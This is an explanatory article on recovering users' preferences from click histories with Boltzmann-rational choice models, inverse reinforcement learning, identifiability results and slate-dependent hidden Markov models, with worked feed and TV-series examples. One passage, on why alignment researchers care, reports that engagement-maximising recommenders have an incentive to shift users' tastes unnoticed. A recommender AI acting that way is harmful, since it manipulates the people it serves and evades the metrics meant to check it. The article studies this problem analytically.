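# Inferring a user's changing preferences from past choices with Boltzmann-rational models

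## From choices to preferences: the basic idea

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from what they choose. In a feed that mixes news and sport, for example, the software that selects the items is the recommender. Each time a user opens the feed, the recommender shows a handful of items, called a slate. The user clicks one, and a server stores the slate and the click. The stored sequence of slates and clicks is the user's history.

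That history does not include what led to the click. The user has preferences, which are the values they attach to the items at that moment, as well as beliefs about the article under each headline, a mood, and some degree of tiredness. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write the preferences at step t as u_t and the whole internal state, including preferences, as z_t. In their model, the current preferences and the slate together determine how likely each click is. The recommender chooses each slate using its policy, a rule based on the history so far.

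Many recommenders already predict clicks, and accurate predictions may be all the operator needs to fill the next slate. But predicted clicks are a poor guide to what the user likes. Suppose the operator shows nine news stories for every sport story. A sport fan will click a fair amount of news because there is little else to click. A model trained on those clicks will predict them correctly, but anyone who treats its predictions as a measure of preference will overestimate how much the fan likes news.

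Economists similarly distinguish reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, from structural models, which try to recover the preferences behind it (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A reduced-form model can forecast the effect of a change if the past data contain enough similar changes, but often they don't. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation, so its sales records provide little evidence about the effect of a lower tax. Economists who had estimated buyers' preferences could still simulate a lower tax and work out whether buyers would be better off. A feed operator faces much the same problem when asking how users would fare under a recommender that nobody has run yet.

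### The Boltzmann rule and its inversion

Getting from clicks back to preferences requires an assumption about how preferences turn into clicks, which is called a choice model. The bluntest one is that people always pick the best item on the slate. Under that assumption a single stray click on a match report would rule out, for good, that the user prefers news. Boltzmann rationality is gentler: better items get more clicks, but worse ones get some. The probability that a user with preferences u clicks item x on slate s is

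P(x | s, u) = exp(β·u(x)) / Σ exp(β·u(y)), with the sum running over every item y on the slate.

The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly the user's clicks depend on the items' values. At β = 0 the user clicks at random, and as β grows the user gets closer to always picking the item with the highest value. Machine-learning researchers call the formula softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. In this form, the user considers only the items on display. Modeling a user who plans ahead requires another term for the value of what comes later.

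In a numerical example of the feed, an item of the kind the user likes is worth 1, any other item is worth 0, β is 2, and the slate is half news and half sport. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, a news lover clicks news with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.881, while a sport lover does so with probability 0.119.

Bayes' rule runs this backwards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out the general form, which for the feed reads

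P(u | x, s) ∝ P(x | s, u) · P(u),

where P(u) is the belief about the user before the click. Say the recommender starts at 50% for "news lover" and 50% for "sport lover", and the user clicks news. The new belief in "news lover" is 0.5 × 0.881 divided by (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119), which is 88.1%. A second news click takes it to 98.2%. A sport click at that second step would instead have taken it straight back to 50%.

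How much a click reveals about a user's preferences depends on what else was on offer, which a simple tally of clicks ignores. On the lopsided feed, with nine news stories and one sport story, the formula predicts that the sport lover clicks news 55% of the time and the news lover 98.5% of the time. One news click therefore raises the belief that the user is the news lover from 50% to only 64%. A sport click would instead lower it from 50% to 3%, because a news lover would rarely choose the only sport story over nine news stories.

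A calculation with the wrong β also gives the wrong belief. At β = 0.5, a news click on the balanced slate is much weaker evidence, and the belief that the user loves news reaches only 62%. At β = 0, the belief doesn't move. At β = −2, which describes a user who tends to click whatever they like less, the same click raises the belief that the user loves sport to 88.1%. Nobody expects many such users, but a sport lover with β = −2 and a news lover with β = 2 click with the same probabilities on every slate, so telling them apart requires an assumption.

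Carroll and colleagues therefore take the form of the choice model as known, and call this "almost a necessity". Some algorithms can learn both how a hidden state behaves and how it relates to the observations at the same time. But the standard one needs linear dynamics and a known number of hidden variables, and Carroll and colleagues expect neither condition to hold for real users. They note that held-out clicks provide a partial check, because a wrong choice model will sometimes predict them worse than a rival does. This check wouldn't rule out the perverse sport lover, since that model makes the same predictions as its rival.

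### Three arguments for the formula

Economists most often justify the exponential in the Boltzmann formula by assuming that chance affects each choice. Each item has a fixed value to the user plus a random bonus at the moment of choosing, perhaps because a headline catches the eye or a friend has just mentioned the match. The user picks the item with the highest total. If the bonuses are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), the choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula exactly, with β equal to 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the bonuses.

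The derivation is short for two items. The news lover clicks news unless the sport bonus exceeds the news bonus by more than 1, the gap in value. The difference between two independent Gumbel bonuses follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of a news click is 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ)). Setting σ to one half gives 0.881 again.

People have interpreted the randomness in different ways. In the psychological tradition of Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, individual choice is itself random, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), a background paper for that year's economics prize. McFadden treated the person's choices as fully determined and attributed the randomness to the analyst's inability to see everything the person is reacting to. Neither interpretation gives a reason to choose the Gumbel distribution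 in particular. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive and that its great appeal is computational, because the simple formula no longer holds with normally distributed shocks, the obvious alternative.

Jeon and colleagues start instead from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for good enough. They suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. The news lover above, who gets an average value of 0.881 when the best option is worth 1, has an ε of 0.119. On a slate with several different values, many patterns of clicking have the same average shortfall. Jeon and colleagues choose the pattern with the greatest entropy, which is the most evenly spread and so requires the fewest assumptions beyond the shortfall. That pattern is the Boltzmann distribution, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β, with a larger ε giving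 a smaller β.

The result gives an analyst who knows only ε a sound reason to use the formula, but it is weaker as an account of how people choose. Simon's satisficer takes an option that meets a threshold, while the derivation fixes only the average value of the choices, so the person it describes will sometimes click the worst option on the slate.

Another derivation of the softmax rule assumes that learning about the options takes effort. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015), whose result Rawat and Rust summarise, imagine a person who first decides how much to find out about the options and then chooses. When entropy measures the effort of getting the information, the best plan leads to softmax choice probabilities. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites a related result by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in which someone who begins indifferent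 between actions can put only limited effort into investigating them, and β reflects that limit. This fits a person skimming headlines fairly well. But Rawat and Rust note that Matějka and McKay's model covers a single decision. Someone who scrolls a feed every day learns what its headlines are worth, and a model of that person would have to carry those beliefs from one step to the next.

The three arguments lead to the same formula but imply different explanations for a stray click. If a news lover clicks on a match report because of a passing bonus, the user wanted that story at that moment. If the user settled for good enough or didn't look closely, the click was a small mistake. An operator who wants to serve this user well would like to know which explanation is right, but can't tell from the log of a single choice.

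### The trouble with duplicates

The sum in the formula cancels when the probability of item x is divided by the probability of item y. The resulting ratio, exp(β·(u(x) − u(y))), depends only on those two items, whatever else is on the slate. Luce made this property an axiom in 1959, and it is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It becomes a problem when the slate contains near-copies.

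If a slate has one news story and one match report, and a user likes both equally, the formula gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second, almost identical report of the same match changes each item's probability to one third, so the total for sport rises to two thirds, although the user has gained no real option. With ten copies of the match report, the formula predicts that even the news lover from the earlier example would click news only 42% of the time, though most people would surely treat the ten reports as one.

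When used for inference, the formula errs in the opposite direction and overestimates the user's taste for news. Suppose the indifferent user treats the ten reports as one and clicks news half the time. The formula predicts that an indifferent user will click news only one time in eleven, so fitting it to these clicks at β = 2 makes news worth 1.15 more than sport, a stronger taste than the declared news lover's. The calculation for the lopsided feed is similarly misleading if the nine news stories are versions of one story, but reasonable if they are about nine different things.

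The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. The Boltzmann rule makes these odd predictions because it obeys the independence principle, though Cundy and Filan, who cite Debreu, say it violates the principle. In the random-bonus story, the fault is that each copy gets its own independent bonus, when two reports of the same match should get the same one. Economists have since built models in which similar options share part of their bonus, but someone then has to decide which options count as similar.

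### From bus routes to user logs

McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to make these ideas practical for empirical models. He set out the method in a 1974 paper, and a typical application was how people travel. The method uses data structured like a click log, recording who the person is, which alternatives were available (car, bus, subway) and which one the person took. In 1987 John Rust extended the approach to people who consider the future as they make a series of choices, which founded the field of dynamic discrete choice.

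Computer scientists came to the problem separately. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, given a reward function that sets the reward for each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed it in 1998. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts that he did so partly to model humans and animals, whose rewards are hard to write down. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms.

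Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the observer knows that behaviour perfectly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this problem to Russell's original paper. Ng and Russell dealt with it by using a heuristic that prefers the reward function that sets the observed behaviour furthest apart from the alternatives. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir recast IRL in Bayesian terms and introduced the softmax formula to the field as a likelihood. Rawat and Rust show that within a few years, one branch of IRL had arrived at almost the same model that economists were using.

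Researchers were slow to apply these methods to people using computers. Early work predicted where a half-finished mouse movement was heading, and some researchers applied IRL to dialogue systems. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2017) presented recovering users' reward functions from interaction logs as a new problem. The data came from an archaeological museum, where visitors could call up objects on eight topics at information points. Of about 21,000 sessions over five months, 4,694 had both interactions and the visitor's details. The researchers split these into 3,559 adult and 1,135 child sessions and estimated one set of reward weights for each group.

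Food had the highest weight for both groups, at 1.36 for adults and 1.50 for children. Architecture had a weight of −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children. Death had 0.13 for adults and 0.65 for children, a difference the paper attributes to children's curiosity about scary things. That may be right, but the paper calls the experiment preliminary and gives no margins of error for the weights, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between the groups is chance. The experiment also had no independent measure of what the visitors liked.

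In a follow-up, *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) used the inferred rewards to change the system. They estimate users' goals from their logs, alter the system so that users can reach those goals more easily, then collect new logs and repeat. They tested this loop on two simulated systems. The method treats all users as having roughly the same goal, as if one person had generated the whole log.

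### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, which nobody knows how to write down in full. Using city planning as an example, Cundy and Filan argue that a designer can specify a goal by hand for a simple environment, but hardly for a task beyond human ability. The system can instead learn the goal from people. Jeon and colleagues argue that many kinds of behaviour besides clicks can serve as evidence. A person who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue, and the Boltzmann rule applies to that choice as it does to a choice between headlines. Errors in the rule would then cause errors in the goal the system infers.

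A recommender complicates this inference because it can change the preferences it is meant to learn. Carroll and colleagues point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content exists for them or because strong tastes bring more engagement than mild ones. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement therefore has an incentive to move users towards those tastes. The usual engagement measures won't detect this, because a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well if the user stayed engaged. As of 2022, nobody had measured how much this happens in practice.

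The one-click calculation doesn't account for changing preferences. A user might click news ten times in January and sport ten times in June, always from balanced slates. Bayes' rule with fixed preferences multiplies the likelihoods of all twenty clicks and gives a probability of exactly 50% that the user prefers news, the same as before the first click.

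## Inverse reinforcement learning when preferences stay fixed

A user whose tastes never change may still pick something they dislike because of what it leads to. Suppose a viewer finds the first episode of a series dull and values it at −1. The second is worth 3, but the service offers it only to people who have watched the first. Leaving is worth 0 at any point. With β at 1, the one-step Boltzmann rule predicts that this viewer starts the series 27% of the time. A viewer who knows what is coming will start it much more often, so recovering the −1 from the viewing log requires a choice model that includes the value of later choices.

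### Users who look ahead

The forward-looking model describes a user who faces a situation s, which covers everything that bears on the choice. In the example, that is how far the viewer has got in the series. In a feed, it would include the slate. Each option a brings an immediate reward r(s, a), which expresses the user's preferences, and leads to a next situation s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user puts on the next step relative to the present one. Two formulas, the soft Bellman equations, tie these together:

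Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β·Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of choosing option a in situation s, including the consequences. V(s) is the value of being in situation s before choosing. The user follows the Boltzmann rule with Q in place of the item's own value, so P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)). In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the value of the best option. The soft version of V(s) is higher, and it approaches the ordinary one as β grows.

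We calculate the values backwards. A viewer who has finished episode 1 can watch episode 2, worth 3, or leave, worth 0, so V there is log(e³ + 1), or 3.05. With γ at 0.9, starting the series is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.05 = 1.74. Leaving at the start is worth 0, so the viewer watches episode 1 with probability 0.851.

An analyst who reads that figure with the one-step rule takes the log of the odds, 0.851 to 0.149, and concludes that episode 1 is worth +1.74, when its true value is negative. More data on the same series won't expose the mistake, because the estimate exactly reproduces the share of viewers who start it. The mistake shows up when the service drops episode 2, because the viewer then starts the series with probability 0.269, while the analyst still expects 0.851. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume this kind of short-sighted user, because they make the probability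 of a choice depend only on its immediate reward.

Duplicate options distort the forward-looking model's predictions, as they do the one-step formula's. In the forward-looking model, they also distort predictions about choices the user makes before seeing the duplicates. If the service lists episode 2 ten times under slightly different titles, V after episode 1 rises from 3.05 to 5.31, and the predicted chance of starting the series rises to 0.978.

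### One set of probabilities, two derivations

Rust derived these equations from the random bonuses that McFadden had used to model single choices. At every step, the user sees a new bonus for each option and picks the option with the highest sum of Q and bonus. V(s) is the expected value of that highest sum before the user sees the bonuses. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale 1/β, this expected value equals the log-sum in the second equation, and the user picks each option with its Boltzmann probability.

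Brian Ziebart and colleagues took a different approach in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL. Their method describes behaviour by features, such as how many episodes of each kind a user watches. Many sets of choice probabilities reproduce the observed averages of these features, and the method picks the set with the greatest entropy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the solution. Each feature has a multiplier that enforces the match, the multipliers are the weights of a reward function, and the probabilities satisfy the soft Bellman equations. The user behaves as if maximising reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

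The two accounts agree because the entropy term in one equals the average bonus in the other. In Rust's model, the expected bonus of an option, given that the user picked it, is −(1/β) · log P(a | s). It is larger for rarer options because people need an unusually good reason to pick them. In the series example, viewers who leave at the start had an average bonus of 1.90 for leaving, while those who stay had an average bonus of only 0.16 for staying. Averaged over all choices, the bonus is the entropy divided by β. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' account, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own choices. But Rust's model assumes that the bonuses are drawn independently at each step, given the situation, which rules out an unrecorded bad mood that lasts all evening.

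Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the user's own choices, which matters when chance affects what comes next. An earlier version of Ziebart's method maximised the entropy of whole histories, including the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer explain that this biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. Applied to a feed, the model would predict that users favour links that lead to unpredictable slates, whether or not they like surprises.

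### The fitting loop

Fitting the model means finding the reward weights that best explain a log of choices. Suppose 1,000 viewers share the preferences above. About 851 of them watch episode 1, and about 811 go on to episode 2. The analyst knows γ and sets the reward for leaving to 0, but has to learn the weights of the two episodes, starting with both at 0.

The first step solves the soft Bellman equations with those weights, which gives a 65.1% chance of starting the series and a 50% chance of continuing. The second step applies these probabilities in order, giving an expected 651 viewers for episode 1 and 326 for episode 2. The third step compares the expected and observed counts, discounting later ones by γ, and changes each weight in proportion to the difference. Both expected counts are too low, so both weights increase, and the three steps repeat.

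The next rounds show why the model has to be solved again each time. With a step size of 1 and counts taken per viewer, the weight of episode 1 climbs to 0.40 over five rounds. By then the weight of episode 2 has risen so far that the model predicts too many viewers will start the series to reach it. The weight of episode 1 then falls below zero and settles at −1, while that of episode 2 settles at 3. With these weights, the expected and observed counts match.

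Matching the counts also maximises the likelihood of the choices, with later choices discounted. The log-probability of a choice is β·(Q − V). When these are summed along a history, the values of the intermediate situations cancel on average, leaving the user's total discounted reward minus the value of the starting point. The slope of the total reward is the observed feature count, and the slope of the starting value is the expected count. Rust's estimation method has the same structure, with an inner loop that solves for the values and an outer loop that improves the parameters. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that estimating the choice probabilities directly from the log avoids solving the model again for every trial weight. Rawat and Rust note that this saves computing time but makes the estimates noisier.

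Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL extends the one-click calculation to whole reward functions and gives a probability for every candidate instead of a single set of weights. Its original likelihood puts ordinary Q values into the softmax formula, as though the user planned on always choosing the best option later and then chose noisily. With this likelihood, the probability of starting the series falls from 0.851 to 0.846. The difference is small here, but it grows when later slates hold many options of similar value.

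The Bayesian approach represents uncertainty more faithfully but is harder to compute. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had shown it working only in fairly simple environments, while methods based on causal entropy had scaled to learning from images and controlling simulated robots. Its estimates of uncertainty also depend on the prior. If two reward functions give every choice the same probability, data can't change their relative odds, so if the prior makes one twice as likely as the other, the posterior will too.

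### What choices leave open

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example of different rewards explaining the same behavior equally well. Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. Even a complete record of the walk fits both explanations, and letting rewards change over time allows still more.

As with single choices, the ratio of two options' probabilities in the same situation depends only on β times the difference between their Q values. With n situations and k options in each, the reward function has n × k entries, but the choice probabilities contain only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, since they must add up to 1 in every situation. This leaves one number per situation undetermined, and Cao and colleagues prove that these numbers are the values V(s). Whatever values an analyst assigns to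 the situations, exactly one reward function has those values and produces the observed choices.

β is a further unknown. A user with β = 2 who values news 1 point above sport clicks exactly like a user with β = 1 who values it 2 points above sport. The same holds with planning, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all probabilities unchanged. A steady news reader may care a great deal about news, or may care mildly and be hard to distract. This does no harm if the operator wants only to rank items for one user. It matters when the operator weighs one user's loss against another's gain.

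Noise in the choices nevertheless helps identify the user's reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers agents who always act optimally. A constant reward explains anything such agents do, because every option is then equally good. Under the Boltzmann rule, a constant reward predicts uniformly random choice, so a log in which the user clearly favours some options is strong evidence against it. How often a noisy user picks one option over another also shows how much better it is, in units of 1/β, while perfectly consistent choices would show only which is better.

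The freedom in V has a concrete form called potential-based shaping, after a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Take any function h that gives each situation a number, and define a new reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s).

The user loses on leaving a situation whatever they gained on entering it, so their choices stay the same. In the series example, setting h to 3 for viewers between episodes and to 0 elsewhere turns a viewer who endures episode 1 to reach episode 2 into someone who enjoys episode 1, is indifferent to episode 2 and hates to leave a story unfinished. Setting h equal to V gives a reward equal to the logarithm of each choice probability divided by β, which fits any record of choices perfectly, whatever the user wants.

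| | Endures episode 1 | Hates unfinished stories | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for leaving at the start | 0 | 0 | −1.90 |
| Reward for episode 1 | −1 | 1.70 | −0.16 |
| Reward for leaving after episode 1 | 0 | −3 | −3.05 |
| Reward for episode 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Chance of starting the series | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Chance if the service withdraws episode 2 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
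| Chance if episode 1 becomes a complete story | 0.269 | 0.846 | 0.851 |

All three columns use the forward-looking model with γ at 0.9. Their predictions are the same for the present series and for the case where viewers can only leave after episode 1. The predictions differ if the service recuts episode 1 so that it ends the story. A viewer who merely endured episode 1 would then have no reason to start, but one who hated unfinished stories would no longer risk being left with one.

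### Assumptions that give a unique answer

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the value of one option in every situation. If leaving is always worth 0 and ends the series, and β is 1, then the value V of any situation is minus the log of the probability of leaving it. Viewers leave after episode 1 with probability 0.047, so V there is 3.05. The log-odds of continuing are 3, so episode 2 has a value of 3. The log-odds of starting the series are 1.74, and subtracting 0.9 × 3.05 gives episode 1 a value of −1, which is correct.

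Fixing the option's reward assumes something about the user's feelings that we can't confirm from the log. If a viewer hates unfinished stories, the same calculation still gives −1 and 3 and fits the choices perfectly, but both numbers are wrong. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. They describe a study of serialized fiction that uses the exit option in this way. They also describe a looser condition, which requires only some known way of choosing whose average reward is zero in every situation.

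The arithmetic also relied on knowing γ. If the analyst wrongly sets it to 0.5, the estimate for episode 1 is +0.22. The estimate is positive when γ is below about 0.57 and negative when it is above, so the analyst's assumption about the viewer's patience determines whether the viewer appears to like the episode. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests how much this matters by searching over discount factors for several agents who share a reward. Across the environments designed for the test, only the true discount factors allowed a reward that explained every agent. But with two agents in a toy environment, every pair of discount factors on the grid allowed a reward that explained both, and about 40% of those rewards transferred poorly to new tasks.

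Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. The probabilities p(s′ | s, a) in the model are the user's own expectations, but analysts generally use the actual frequencies instead, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Suppose the viewers had never heard of episode 2 and took episode 1 for a complete film. A start rate of 0.851 would then mean that episode 1 is worth +1.74 to them, as the one-step analyst concluded. If they thought there was an even chance of a second episode, the value would be +0.37. The discount factor and the believed chance of a second episode appear only as a product in the formula for starting the series, so a patient viewer who doubts that there is a second episode can start the series as often as an impatient viewer who is sure of it.

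An analyst who knows the rewards can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes servers want only to win the game, and then estimates what they believe about each direction of serve. With a recommender's feed, the analyst doesn't know the user's rewards. Few users know the recommender's policy either, so a click may reflect a taste for the item or a mistaken idea of what the recommender will do in response. Methods that work directly from recorded transitions, without modelling p(s′ | s, a), have the same problem, because they assume that users' expectations match those transitions.

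Narrowing the class of possible rewards also helps identify the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies a standard model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 situations. Observing the firm in two environments is not enough to determine a general reward function. But if the analyst knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same observations determine all three weights exactly. To apply this to a feed, an analyst would have to know with similar confidence which properties of an item users care about.

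### Watching the same user in two environments

An analyst can observe the user in a second environment instead of adding assumptions about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, provided the user has the same reward function in both and the environments differ sufficiently in their discount factors or in how situations follow from choices. In the series example, the second environment could be the recut version in which episode 1 is a complete story. If 26.9% of viewers start it, episode 1 must be worth 1 less than leaving at the start. Choices in the original series then imply that being between episodes is worth (1.74 + 1)/0.9, or 3.05, which rules out the viewer who hates unfinished stories.

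*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an intuition for what "sufficiently" means. Each environment on its own permits a family of shaped rewards. If both families contain the same false reward, observing both environments cannot rule it out. Rolland and colleagues check for this by stacking the two environments' transition probabilities, weighted by their discount factors, into a single matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of situations. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 situations each, the rank was 35 every time, as required. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often a move went astray from 40% to 20% was enough to meet the condition.

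They also prove that some rewards can't be inferred, however many environments the analyst observes. This happens when part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what users choose. Adding 5 points to the reward for every option on rainy days changes no decision, because users can't make it rain, so the analyst can't tell from their clicks how much they enjoy rainy days.

Even when the rank condition holds, estimates are poor if the environments differ only slightly. Suppose the second version of the series ends after episode 1 for 5% of viewers and continues as before for the rest, and all viewers know these odds in advance. With 1,000 viewers per version, the standard error on the value of being between episodes is about 2.7, for a true value of 3.05. If the second version always ends after episode 1, the standard error falls to 0.13. Cao and colleagues note more generally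 that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't become large errors in the reward.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in an environment that changes over time could replace two people in different environments. A major update to a recommender would be such a change. But the user would have to notice the update and adapt to it, and their preferences would have to stay the same throughout. If the user's taste for the series grew between the two observations, the analyst would wrongly attribute the effect of that growth to the value of what comes later.

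A known deadline can sometimes help identify rewards, as a second environment can. Near the end of a fixed-length session, the user has less future to consider, so they may choose differently from the same slate at different times. These differences separate immediate rewards from later ones. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyses fixed-length sessions in which each choice has a deterministic outcome. It shows that the total reward of a history is always identifiable up to a constant. If users can also get from any state to any other, the rewards of single choices are identifiable in a long enough session if and only if the environment isn't periodic.

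A feed that strictly alternates between news slates and sport slates is periodic, so adding 1 to every reward on a news slate and subtracting 1/γ from every reward on a sport slate leaves all choices unchanged. A button that reloads the same slate would break the alternation and make the rewards identifiable. Similarly, Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze to let the mouse stay where it is.

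The positive results don't extend to every random environment. In one counterexample, the next situation is completely random whatever the agent does. One situation gives a reward 10 points higher than the rest, yet the agent chooses at random, as it would if all situations gave the same reward. A feed would have this problem if its recommender ignored clicks. Clicks would still show which items on a slate a user prefers, but not how much the user prefers one slate to another.

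### Predictions that need no unique answer

An operator often needs a forecast more than a reward function, and some forecasts are the same for every reward function that fits the user's past choices. The easiest case is predicting more of the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a program with the same expected feature counts as the user also earns the same expected total reward, whatever the true weights are. The program can therefore do as well as the user without learning what the user wants.

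Removing an option is also safe, provided the analyst uses the forward-looking model and every other option still leads where it did before. Shaping subtracts the same h(s) from the Q value of every option in a situation, so it cancels when the remaining options are compared. This is why all three columns of the table give 0.269 when the service withdraws episode 2. Adding a bonus of known size to one option is safe for the same reason, if the bonus is in the same units as the inferred rewards. Changing where options lead isn't safe in general, because the old shaping terms no longer cancel. A new recommender policy usually makes this kind of change, since it alters which slates follow a click.

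Rolland and colleagues showed that forecasts carry over to a new environment exactly when observing the user there would add nothing to what the earlier environments revealed about the reward, even if the reward stays ambiguous. They tested this on a grid where wind that the agent can't influence pushes the agent off course. The reward can't be identified there, however many agents are observed, but any reward that fitted four agents under four wind patterns also produced the best behaviour under a new pattern. In the investment model, two environments with small productivity shocks were enough to predict behaviour in a third whose shocks were at least 15 times larger.

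When a forecast depends on the choice of reward, an analyst can keep every candidate and report the range of forecasts. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build a set of candidates without the Boltzmann rule. Their method takes a limit on how far each person's behaviour may fall short of optimal, and keeps every reward under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding people can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The paper also constructs data on which a maximum entropy estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount, even when the observed people, taken together, come arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. Someone must supply the limits for the method to work. The limits alone don't rule out useless candidates, such as a reward that is the same everywhere, so the method includes additional steps to reduce this ambiguity.

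For the series, all the rewards that fit under the Boltzmann rule give the same forecast, 0.269, if the service withdraws episode 2. If it instead recuts episode 1 as a complete story, the forecast could be anything between 0 and 1. An analyst can narrow this range to between 0.269 and 0.475 by assuming that leaving at the start is worth 0 and that leaving a story halfway lowers a viewer's reward by between 0 and 1 point.

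## Tracking preferences that change

A model with fixed preferences can't account for a user who clicks news ten times in January and sport ten times in June. Allowing a small chance of change fixes this. Suppose that after each click, a news lover has a 1% chance of becoming a sport lover, and vice versa. On balanced slates, the January clicks raise the probability that the user is a news lover from 50% to 99.8%. The first three sport clicks in June lower it to 16%, and all ten lower it to 0.2%. Given all twenty clicks, the probability that the user began the year as a news lover is 99.8%.

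In this example, preferences change at the same rate whatever the user sees. An operator also wants to know whether the slates cause the change, and how a different recommender would affect the same users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues designed a method to forecast that effect before the operator deploys the new recommender.

### A hidden state that the slate can change

A hidden Markov model describes a state that an observer can't see directly. The state changes step by step, the next state depends only on the current one, and each step produces something the observer can see. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018) applies the standard version to recommendation, with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. Such a model can detect that a user's tastes have changed, but it predicts the same future tastes under every recommender, so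 an operator can't use it to compare how two recommenders would affect those tastes.

Carroll and colleagues let the slate affect how a user's internal state changes. After a user sees slate s, their state moves from z to z′ with probability P(z′ | z, s). The state z has to contain everything about the user that affects later behaviour. For example, if tired users change their minds more easily, z has to include tiredness as well as preferences.

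Statisticians call this a non-homogeneous hidden Markov model, and Carroll and colleagues cite a 1999 model of rainfall as a precedent. In the closely related input-output hidden Markov model of Yoshua Bengio and Paolo Frasconi, an observed input influences both the hidden state and the output. *The Generalized Cascade Click Model* (2021) uses this model to unify models of clicks. In a feed, the input is the slate and the output is the click. The textbook version takes the inputs as given, but a recommender chooses its slates in response to earlier clicks.

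### Updating, predicting and looking back

If the analyst knows the dynamics, tracking the user takes two formulas, which alternate. The first one, filtering, updates the belief about the current state after a click:

after(z) ∝ P(x | s, u) · before(z)

The other, prediction, moves the belief on to the next step:

next(z′) = Σ P(z′ | z, s) · after(z), with the sum running over every current state z.

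The result, next(z′), serves as before(z) when the user makes the next click.

Suppose the feed's user is in one of two states, "news lover" or "sport lover". Carroll and colleagues describe a slate by the share of each kind of item and weight the Boltzmann rule by that share, so P(x | s, u) is proportional to s(x) · exp(β·u(x)), where s(x) is the share of kind x and u(x) is the user's utility for it. Take a slate that is 80% news, with β = 2 and a utility of 1 for the kind the user loves and 0 for the other. For a news lover, news has a weight of 0.8 × 7.39 = 5.91 and sport has a weight of 0.2, so the probability of a news click is 0.967. For a sport lover, the weights are 0.8 and 1.48, and the probability is 0.351.

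A news click raises the probability that the user is a "news lover" from 50% to 0.967 / (0.967 + 0.351), or 73.4%. With an even slate, the same click would have raised it to 88.1%.

Suppose that seeing this news-heavy slate turns a sport lover into a news lover with probability 0.2, and that news lovers never switch. The prediction step then adds a fifth of the remaining 26.6%, which raises the belief that the user is a news lover to 78.7%. Of the total rise of 28.7 points, 23.4 come from learning about the user and 5.3 from the chance that the slate changed them. A sport click would have lowered the belief to 4.8%, and the prediction step would then have raised it to 23.8%, since the slate might have converted the user after the click.

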